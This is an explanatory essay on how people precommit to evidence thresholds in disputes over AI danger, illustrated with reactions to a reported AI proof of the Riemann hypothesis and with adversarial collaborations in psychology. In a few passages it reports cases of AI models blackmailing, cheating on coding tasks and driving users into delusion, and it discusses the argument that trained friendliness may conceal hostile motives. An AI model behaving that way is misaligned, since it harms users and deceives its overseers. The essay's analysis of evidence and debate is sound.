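# Precommitting to evidence thresholds in disputes over AI danger

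## What it means to commit in advance to a standard of evidence

In a dispute over evidence, a precommitment is a public statement, made before the evidence is in, of which result would change one's view or conduct, and how. The evidence threshold is the result that would trigger the change. Scientists who disagree have long used precommitments to hold each other to their word, and people who argue about the dangers of AI now use them too. They disagree about ultimate questions, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) by 2100. Skeptics give that a low probability and the concerned a high one. Each camp accuses the other of goalpost shifting, which means changing what counts as sufficient evidence after seeing the result, without conceding that the result met or missed the old standard.

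One such dispute began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but argued against reading much into it. He noted that Alpöge had steered the work for months, and that the pair had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and on a huge library of formalized mathematics that has no counterpart in medicine or business. He compared it to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and changed little else. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalled that in September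 2024 Marcus had rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by raising the hope that AI might solve this problem. Together, Marcus's two statements look like a shifting standard, since the feat was too far-fetched to mention in 2024 but told us little about AI in general once it was done. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) teased skeptics in general with his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, an ironic use of a dismissive term for language models coined in 2021.

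The charge against the concerned is about harm that has not happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely meet anything hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these models over and over to sound friendly, so friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what goes on inside. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that one could explain away anybody's kindness like this: a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison it. They conclude that the theory only ever explains data after the fact. (The three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.)

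### The main forms of precommitment

Some precommitments are just dated posts. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people on the forum LessWrong "seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell once a price falls to an exact level, but admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today".

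Other forms of commitment define the threshold more precisely. In an adversarial collaboration, a format that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, scientists who disagree design a study together, usually with a neutral party, and agree beforehand what each outcome would mean. They often also preregister the study by filing a dated public record of their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data.

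A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. For someone who would worry far more about AI if a model sabotaged its operators unprompted, whether a model will do so is a crux. People could answer that question years before 2100.

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event, assuming that another happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. A person can state in advance, in numbers, how a warning sign would change their mind by giving one probability of catastrophe if the sign appears and another if it does not.

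In a bet, people back their forecasts with money or reputation. They need resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether the question came out yes or no, and an adjudicator, the person or body that applies them. In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and asked whether bets shouldn't be over verifiable predictions instead of over which speaker sways an audience.

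A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. This is a promise about conduct, so the developer can keep it without changing its mind about anything.

### Why shared evidence can widen a gap

Two people who agree on how strongly an observation would support a claim may still disagree after making it, because their conclusions also depend on how likely each thought the claim was beforehand.

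Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. Suppose a concerned person puts the probability of the danger at 20%, a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, and they agree that a certain observation is ten times likelier if the danger is real. When they make that observation, the concerned person's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. The skeptic's go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Both moved in the same direction by exactly the amount they had promised, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

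On the odds scale the distance has not changed at all: the concerned person's odds were about 250 times the skeptic's before, and they still are. Only more evidence brings the two percentages together. If further observations come in, each ten times likelier under the danger whatever the earlier ones showed, the forecasts run like this:

| Observations so far | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap in points |
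|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 9% | 87 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 91% | 9 |

The two sides do converge, but they need four clear observations, each shifting the odds tenfold, before they sound like they agree. With AI, people may not get that many before they learn the outcome from the harm itself.

The example also assumes that the pair agree on the likelihood ratio, which real disputants often do not. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result that people had chosen beforehand as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts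 that Yudkowsky named the threshold in advance and that powerful AI is now close. He still finds the proof reassuring, because superhuman research ability arrived before broad ability to act in the world, and because Claude worked for weeks with little supervision on a task where Alpöge would hardly have noticed if it had wrongly declared the problem out of reach. A commenter under the post replied that the news is excellent if alignment (getting an AI's aims to match what its makers intend) is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but that if alignment is far harder, the proof mostly means that dangerous systems are nearer.

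A precommitment has to name an observation and specify its likelihood ratio, or at least which side the observation would favor. The other side must have accepted this beforehand.

### How far a person can expect to move

A forecast made today also limits what the forecaster can expect to think tomorrow. Suppose that some warning sign will either appear or not. A catastrophe can come with the sign or without it, so its probability is a sum of two parts:

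P(catastrophe) = P(sign) × P(catastrophe if sign) + P(no sign) × P(catastrophe if no sign)

Today's forecast (the left side) must equal the average of the two forecasts the person might hold after looking, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is (the right side). For example, suppose the same concerned person starts at 20% and thinks the sign has a 50% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it is not, which keeps the ratio at ten. They then give the sign a 14% chance of appearing overall. Their forecast rises to 71.4% if it appears and falls to 11.6% if it does not, and 0.14 × 71.4 plus 0.86 × 11.6 is about 20.

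It follows that anyone who counts an observation as evidence of danger must count its absence as evidence against. In the passages that Barnett and colleagues reproduce, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models blackmailing, cheating on coding tasks and driving users into delusion, and write that their theory predicts such things. If these cases raise their forecast, their absence would have had to lower it. The drop could be small, and the arithmetic supports them more on this point than their critics do. When a sign is unlikely to appear even if the danger is real, its absence should change a forecast very little. Someone who counts the bad behavior as evidence can therefore consistently say that its absence would be "not very much evidence" against the danger, but not that it would be no evidence.

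The limit is tightest for people with very low forecasts. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% gives some chance, q, to ending above 1%. The average of their possible future forecasts has to be 0.1%, but it would be more than q × 1% even if every other path led to zero, so q must be less than 10%. Similarly, they must give less than a 1-in-100 chance to ending above 10%, and less than 1 in 500 to ending above 50%. A skeptic who says "I'll probably be at 1% once I've seen the next few models" has made an error and ought to be higher already. One who expects their forecast to stay the same may sound stubborn but may simply be consistent. People who are more concerned can consistently give a much higher chance to a large drop. Someone at 20% can give up to about an 82% chance to ending at 2% or lower, as long as the remaining paths lead to forecasts close to 100%.

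A real surprise can still change someone's estimate a great deal. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1%, and who gave a sign only a 1% chance of appearing, could rise to as much as 10% when it appears. Large surprises do happen in this field. Häggström notes that days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in 2035.

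The skeptic and the concerned person can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they give the sign different chances of appearing. Suppose they give it the same chance. By the same averaging, the concerned person's later forecasts average 20% and the skeptic's average 0.1%, with identical weights, so the gap between them must average 19.9 points, just what it is today. If one answer would narrow the gap, the other would widen it.

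Suppose a concerned person thinks a sign has an even chance of appearing by 2028, and would move their forecast of the ultimate question to 38% if it does and 2% if it does not. A skeptic gives the sign a 1% chance, and would move to 5% if it appears and about 0.05% if it does not. The gap between their forecasts would shrink to about 2 points without the sign and grow to 33 with it. Weighting these outcomes by their own probabilities, the concerned person expects a gap of about 17 points and the skeptic expects one of about 2. Both therefore expect a smaller gap than today's, though the skeptic expects nearly all the change to come from the concerned person. Forecasting researchers have measures for both quantities. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own forecast of the ultimate question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much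 they expect the answer to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts.

### Where the blame can go

The arithmetic assumes that the observation bears on the claim in dispute, and a determined person can always deny that it does. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 to the whole body of a person's beliefs. A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works, nothing else interferes, and the test measures what people think it measures. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone can't determine which, a difficulty known as the Duhem-Quine problem.

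Arguments over the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human, show that people can respond to the same evidence in several ways. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three reactions to large language models. Some people believe that the models passed and infer that they show signs of intelligence. Others accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, which means giving up the assumption that the test measures intelligence. Still others deny that the models have passed. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 but barely made the news, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* treats this muted reaction as part of a pattern in which people change the definition with every advance.

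The response to the Riemann proof is a clearer example. Häggström reports the suggestion that if someone solves a problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Someone who accepts this can keep believing that AI is far from deep research by giving up the belief that this problem required it. Häggström considers such suggestions mostly "cope". Soares conceded the point but inferred that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be too. When Soares and Yudkowsky discount friendly chatbots, they similarly keep the theory of alien motives and give up the assumption that a model's conduct reveals its motives.

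Defending a theory against contrary evidence by changing another assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the spot. Later he tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed it. Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory.

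### Fair revision and goalpost shifting

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who worked on this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, accepted that scientists shield the "hard core" of a theory by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. He called a line of research progressive if its adjustments yield new predictions and some of these come true, as with Neptune, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts already known. "The problem was easier than expected" makes no new prediction until its proponent says which other hard problems should now be solved quickly and which should not. Soares's reply includes something of that kind.

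Each camp in the AI dispute accuses the other of degenerating, mostly without using the word. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was, and that the next models were better each time. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that language models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along. These accounts come from opponents, so one would want to check the original statements before accepting them.

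Lakatos's standard also works slowly, since it may take decades to see whether a line of research has paid off. He allowed that a person may rationally stay with a degenerating one, provided they do not deny its poor record. For a single change of standard, in a dispute that is still running, three narrower tests are more useful:

1. Did the person announce the change before the result was in?
2. Did they concede what the result showed by the old standard?
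3. Would they also have made the change had the result been favorable to their side?

A revision can fail the first of these tests and still be fair, because people do learn that an AI test was poor by seeing a system pass it. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* uses the term "false summits" for abilities that once looked sufficient for "reasoning" or "understanding" but no longer do when a language model has them. It argues that the standard complaint about moving goalposts is "too quick". That seems right, but someone who has learned that an AI test was poor can say so, and can stop citing old failures on it. The third test of a revision is the hardest to apply, since nobody observes the result that did not happen. The best substitute is to check how the person treated earlier results on the same AI test when those results supported their view.

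Marcus does better on these tests than Häggström's reminder suggests, though not perfectly. He points to his 2024 post predicting that formally verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than in other fields, so he had stated that part of his position in advance. He grants that the result is amazing, but does not mention his rebuke of the OpenAI employee. And if he would have counted ten more years of failure on the Riemann hypothesis as evidence against current AI, he has to count the success as some evidence in its favor.

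The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, which the AI proofs do not. This standard is old, though it could look like a redefinition after the event. Philosophers have argued since 1976, when a computer helped to prove the four-color theorem, over whether a proof that no human can survey is really a proof. The remaining question is whether De Toffoli and Duede would have been just as strict with an opaque machine *disproof*, or with a 250,000-page argument by a human.

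The verdict on Yudkowsky and Soares differs from one piece of evidence to the next. Yudkowsky named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, which even Snider grants while disputing what follows from it. Barnett and colleagues have the stronger case on friendly behavior, because Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior as confirmation but attribute good behavior to training, even though training shaped both. To pass the third test, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say how much good behavior, and of what kind, would lower their forecast.

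## Three disputes in psychology where both sides agreed on the test

Daniel Kahneman began asking scientists to say in advance what would change their minds after he failed to settle a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In his lecture on the method, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls that about forty years earlier they were studying an effect in visual perception and disagreed about the role of attention in it. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then they would run it. The results came out as he had predicted, but within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why they fitted her view. When she finally designed a test of his theory and it went against him, he too found a reason why the result fitted his view.

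People are better at explaining away a result they dislike once they have seen it, which Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit." Before the experiment, they reason forward from their theory and can't easily think of the extra assumption that would lead to the unwelcome result, so they provisionally concede that the test is fair. Afterwards, they can work backward from the result to find that assumption, which is much easier. On this account, people who break a precommitment usually do so in good faith, believing their only mistake was failing to see that the experiment proved nothing.

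### Kahneman's protocol

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, published a protocol for researchers who disagree. Before anyone collects data, the opponents look for results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and say how they would interpret results that go against their own theories. An arbiter whom both trust writes these statements down so that nobody can argue later about what was said. The arbiter also rules on disagreements and controls the data. If one party refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened. The opponents agree to deadlines and to a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree.

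The protocol also has everyone accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, based on what it learned from a result it disliked. People will think of new objections once they see the results, and this rule gives each side one chance to turn an objection into a prediction.

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, agreed on how to test their disagreement about a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31, outspoken and deeply concerned with discrimination. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. Hertwig thought the error would go away if people were asked how many of 100 such women fit each description, provided the wording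 was clear. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". So they agreed to use the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" in the question about 100 women. Hertwig expected this to remove the error, and Kahneman did not.

In the first experiment, one group of students guessed on average that 24.6 of the 100 women were bank tellers, and another group guessed 40.2 for the longer phrase, so Kahneman was right. Hertwig then used his extra experiment to remove an unrelated item that students had also rated. The averages became 21.4 and 21.8, and the error disappeared, which Kahneman said completely surprised him. In his own extra experiment, Kahneman included five unrelated items and had students rank everything first. The error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8.

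Neither gave up his theory, but Hertwig granted that ambiguous wording was only one factor, and Kahneman granted that some conditions override the stereotype. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2021 study in which Chandrashekar and colleagues again found the error in the Linda problem but found no support for Hertwig's explanation. The method was older than its inventors thought. The *Erratum* (2001) to their article acknowledges that Edwin Locke had already worked in much the same way with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

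### Money and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which asked yes-or-no questions such as whether people had felt happy, or worried, for much of the previous day. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones, usually three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so doubling income from $100,000 to $200,000 went with about the same increase in happiness as doubling it from $30,000 to $60,000.

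Kahneman and Killingsworth asked Mellers to help them find out how both could be right. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) explains that they started by writing down what they already agreed on. Both studies were meant to measure the same thing, and prompting people during the day was the better way to do it. Kahneman therefore accepted the straight line for average happiness. Killingsworth accepted that the plateau was a robust finding and should also appear somewhere in his own data. They guessed that it would appear among unhappy people.

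They also specified where the bend should be. The 2010 study put it at or below $90,000, which inflation turned into $97,000, and Killingsworth's income brackets made $100,000 the natural place to divide the sample. They then compared how steeply happiness rose with log income on either side of that line, separately for unhappier and happier people:

| Happiness percentile | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
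|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles of happiness, the slope above $100,000 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at the 20th it is borderline. From about the 30th percentile to the middle, happiness rises at much the same rate above $100,000 as below. At the 85th it rises faster above $100,000, which nobody had expected. Killingsworth had missed these differences because he looked at averages, in which the flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top partly cancel out.

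Kahneman and Deaton's mistake was to measure happiness with questions that could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, because high earners already averaged 89% of the maximum score on the questions about positive feelings. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test that nearly every healthy old person passes, which can measure dementia but not intelligence. If Kahneman and Deaton had called their scale "unhappiness", they would have claimed only that money stops relieving misery beyond a certain point. All these effects are small. Median happiness is about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

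Sharing the data made this possible in two ways. Killingsworth's continuous scale was detailed enough to show both patterns, whereas yes-or-no answers could not have separated the happy from the very happy, however they were reanalyzed. And because both men had already accepted the data as sound, neither could blame the measurements for a result he disliked. But the commitment was looser than under the 2001 protocol. Killingsworth had already published on these data, and he ran the new analysis himself, while under the protocol the arbiter would have controlled the data.

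Critics have since found problems with the reconciliation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the two-part model but estimated the dividing line from the data. The best fit was between $175,000 and $250,000, and above $200,000 happiness was flat for every group, including the happiest. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the original model lets happiness jump at the line, and that for the unhappiest 15% it jumps upward at $100,000, which makes no sense as a plateau. In models without a preset dividing line, a straight line fit about as well as a curve. Any flattening came only after $200,000, where data are sparse because about 91% of the participants earned less. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to talk of an "unhappy group"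 because the method compares the least happy people at each income with the least happy at other incomes, and someone who got a raise might well change rank.

Because the collaborators fixed the line beforehand, they could not fairly be accused of choosing a convenient one, but it could still be wrong. Kahneman's main concession survives these criticisms, because his yes-or-no questions are weak wherever the line is drawn. The sharp division at $100,000 looks much less certain. Deaton did not take part and, according to the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses its conclusions.

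### Smiling and mood

The dispute about smiling started less well, because the original author never fully agreed to the test. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Holding it between the teeth forces something like a smile, and holding it with the lips forces a pout. The researchers told participants that the study was about how disabled people manage everyday tasks, so the participants presumably did not know they were smiling. On a scale from 0 to 9, the smilers rated the cartoons 5.14 on average and the pouters 4.32, a difference of 0.82. The study became a textbook example of the facial feedback hypothesis, the idea that facial expressions influence emotions as well as being influenced by them.

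Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with a preregistered protocol and analysis. They tested 2,533 people and kept 1,894 after strict exclusions. The average difference was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction and eight did not, about the split expected by chance. None found a difference as large as the original study's 0.82.

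Strack had supplied the original materials and made early suggestions, but he declined to review the final protocol and proposed other experts to do it. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore had no statement from him of what a null result would mean. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he praised the effort in a commentary published with the report, but was surprised by the result because his own and other laboratories had confirmed the finding many times. He suggested several reasons for the failure. One was that the replicators had filmed participants to check how they held the pen, as an expert reviewer had advised, and people who know they are on camera may become self-conscious and pay less attention to what they feel.

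This objection came too late to pass the first of the three tests for goalpost shifting. It could still have been right, and unlike many such objections it led to a new prediction. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026) describes an experiment in which Noah and colleagues ran the pen task with and without a camera, and found the effect only without one. Marsh and colleagues later found it without a camera too. But a meta-analysis of 286 effects from 137 studies of facial feedback found significant effects whether or not the researchers had openly filmed people. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (2023) explains the difference between the original study and the replication by suggesting that company strengthens the effect, which is hard to reconcile with Strack's idea. It is easy to devise an explanation that fits two known results, so these explanations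 needed a new test.

Supporters, critics and undecided researchers, including Strack, worked together to design *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022). They first agreed that, if the hypothesis is true, people should at minimum report feeling happier when they pose a happy face than when they pose a neutral one. They then built their remaining disagreements into the design. Some theorists thought that only a natural-looking smile would work, so one group of participants copied photographs of smiling actors and another moved only some of the relevant muscles. At a reviewer's request, a further group did the pen task. Half the participants saw pleasant pictures, to test whether a smile can start a feeling or only strengthen one. People who guess the purpose of such a study may report what they think the researchers want, so the main analysis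 excluded everyone who showed any awareness of it.

That last rule was expensive. Of 3,878 participants in 19 countries, all tested online because of the pandemic, 46% showed some awareness, and after other exclusions 1,504 remained. Where the 2016 team had checked poses on video, this one asked participants how well their faces matched a picture of an actor. The difference in reported happiness between happy and neutral poses, on a scale with a range of six points, depended heavily on the task:

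| Task | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an actor's smile | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Moving some of the muscles | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.56 |
| Pen in mouth | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |

For the pen task, the data were about six to nine times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The collaboration had predicted effects of about the same size in all three tasks, and larger effects with pleasant pictures. The pen result contradicted the first prediction, and the pictures made no significant difference to the effect of posing. The two tasks that worked also made people happier than a filler task did, which is evidence against the idea that posing only seemed to work because the neutral poses were boring and made people less happy. People who held the pen in a smile were slightly less happy than after the filler task.

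The claim that survived is that people who deliberately pose a smile feel slightly happier, by about 7% to 8% of the scale. The 1988 study became famous for a much more striking claim, that people found cartoons funnier when they were smiling without knowing it. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (2022), Coles suggests that holding a pen may involve some teeth-clenching that a real smile does not. If so, the original method was never a good test of the hypothesis, and its positive result was not good evidence either.

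Strack co-authored the paper that reported this, which few people in his position have done. Its abstract calls the evidence from the pen task "less conclusive", which is slightly milder than the results section, where the same evidence is called moderate support for no effect.

### Willpower

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students who had to resist the cookies and eat radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who could have the cookies kept going for about 19. Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. He called this ego depletion. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests of the idea and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is substantial for psychology.

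Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis then led a replication, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. They used a procedure that had given another team a positive result, published in 2014. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a key when they saw the letter *e*. In the supposedly depleting version, they had to not press the key if another vowel was nearby. Then they did a second task that required concentration. The replication found an effect of 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

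The organizers turned down other procedures that Baumeister had proposed, and after some discussion he reluctantly agreed to this one. In their reply to the null result, *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, he and Kathleen Vohs argued that the procedure had not depleted anyone. In the older version of the letter task, people first crossed out every *e* until it became a habit, then needed self-control to break that habit when the rule changed. The replication left out the first stage, so people had no habit to break.

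The objection is plausible, and it partly passes the first test for goalpost shifting, since Baumeister had asked for different methods beforehand. But he did agree to the test, and an agreement is of little use to the other side if it can be withdrawn once the result is known. Baumeister and Vohs do badly on the second test, because in their reply they treated the study as a mistake and conceded almost nothing to it. The third test is whether they would have rejected the procedure if the result had been positive. Nobody can know, but supporters of the theory had for years counted positive results from many different tasks, many of them less like the original cookies and radishes experiment than this one.

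Vohs then tested the theory with methods that its supporters considered good. She worked with Brandon Schmeichel, another longtime depletion researcher, and a group that included Wagenmakers. Their study, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), included 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures. The effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant.

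The team had also specified that the theory should predict an effect of about 0.3, give or take 0.15. This made it possible to calculate a likelihood ratio, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of about that size. Someone who had put the probability of such an effect at 90%, and of no effect at 10%, should have lowered the 90% to about 69% on this result alone. That is a real shift but far from a refutation, so a person who starts out confident can still be fairly confident after a large study.

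When the team put back the participants it had excluded, the effect became 0.08 and reached significance. The team reported this analysis as exploratory. Also in 2021, Junhua Dang and colleagues found a small but significant effect of 0.10 in a separate project with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people. So depletion may exist, but at about a sixth of the size the literature suggested in 2010.

Vohs passes all three tests this time. She helped choose the methods in advance and reported that the preregistered analyses gave no evidence for the effect, leaving herself no excuse to dismiss the result. Baumeister has continued to defend the theory, in a version where people conserve willpower well before it runs out. That version may be right, but a null result is easier to explain if people can save willpower for later, so its defenders need to state when depletion should appear and when it should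 not. Michael Inzlicht, who had built much of his career on the effect, said publicly in 2016 that he had lost confidence in it.

### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

People who agree on the method and accept the numbers can still disagree about the result if nobody has said how large an effect would count. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right…*, brought together psychologists with three views on who is most reluctant to change their mind. The views were that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, that neither side is more rigid than the other, and that extremists on both sides are more rigid than moderates. The third view could be true alongside either of the others.

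The adversaries listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity and rated each for quality and political bias. The only one that satisfied everybody was how far people move toward new evidence. They then tested 52 political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that would be equally easy for both political sides to accept. For example, one participant might read that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read about research supporting it, and rated it again. A moderator who had never published as lead author in support of any of the three views did the analysis.

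The two preregistered studies had 6,181 participants in total and measured how far people moved toward the evidence on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first, conservatives moved 17.7 points and liberals 20.4. In the second, they moved 12.8 and 14.7. In both studies the gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation, or half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. Extremists also moved slightly less than moderates, by 1.0 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremism.

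In the paper, the whole team accepts these numbers but expects each side to see reasonably strong support for its own view. Supporters of the first view can point out that the gap ran in the same direction in both studies and that no measure showed liberals to be significantly more rigid. Supporters of symmetry can cite how close the gap is to zero and the several measures of conservatism that showed no link at all. The team agrees that researchers should stop asking who is more rigid and ask instead in which situations politics makes people rigid.

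The adversaries had deliberately set no minimum effect size. Bowes and colleagues explain that any exact cutoff would have been arbitrary, that earlier research offered no suitable benchmark, and that interpreting the results together was part of the point. These reasons are understandable, but leaving out a minimum undid much of the benefit of the careful design. A large enough study will almost always refute a prediction of "no difference", since two groups of people are rarely identical in anything. To test symmetry fairly, the parties would have had to say how small a difference counts as none.

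Even an arbitrary cutoff would have produced a verdict only if the parties had also agreed which estimate to apply it to. If they had agreed that a gap below 0.1 standard deviations meant symmetry, the results would have narrowly missed the cutoff in both studies, where the gaps were 0.11 and 0.10. But the paper's headline figure for the combined data is 0.05, which would have met it easily. The combined gap is smaller than either study's because people in the first study moved more, whatever their politics, and that study had proportionally more conservatives, so merging the two raises the conservatives' average.

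### How often anyone changes their mind

Kahneman's record with adversarial collaboration, up to the time of his lecture, gives little reason to expect it to change opponents' minds. He counts three collaborations in which he and his opponents ran experiments. All three had messy results, and in each, both sides made some wrong predictions. In one, he had held that people regret their actions more than their failures to act, while Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people dwell more on what they never did. Kahneman replied that such regret is wistful and not very intense. When they tested this together, the regret turned out to be mostly wistful but sometimes intense.

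Kahneman came to think that opponents should choose their tests together, because scientists unconsciously choose experiments that are likely to favor them, and an opponent pushes for ones that might embarrass them. His happiest collaboration with an opponent was with Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition. It took six or seven years and involved no experiments. They agreed on when an expert's hunches can be trusted and became close friends, but neither changed his basic attitude to experts.

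Kahneman expected bystanders, rather than the disputants, to change their minds. When other laboratories failed to reproduce famous studies of behavioral priming, in which a subtle reminder of old age supposedly makes people walk more slowly, the original researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject. Kahneman had devoted a chapter of a bestselling book to those studies and publicly retracted it, but later noticed that he could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result. He predicted that the theorists of consciousness who had just signed commitments to take unwelcome results seriously would go back on them.

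## Two theories of consciousness tested against each other

The theorists Kahneman had in mind defended two rival accounts of how brains produce experience. Stanislas Dehaene represented global neuronal workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory. They let a larger group, the Cogitate Consortium, test both theories in one experiment, and agreed beforehand which results would count against their theories. The consortium's report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), came out in Nature seven years after planning began.

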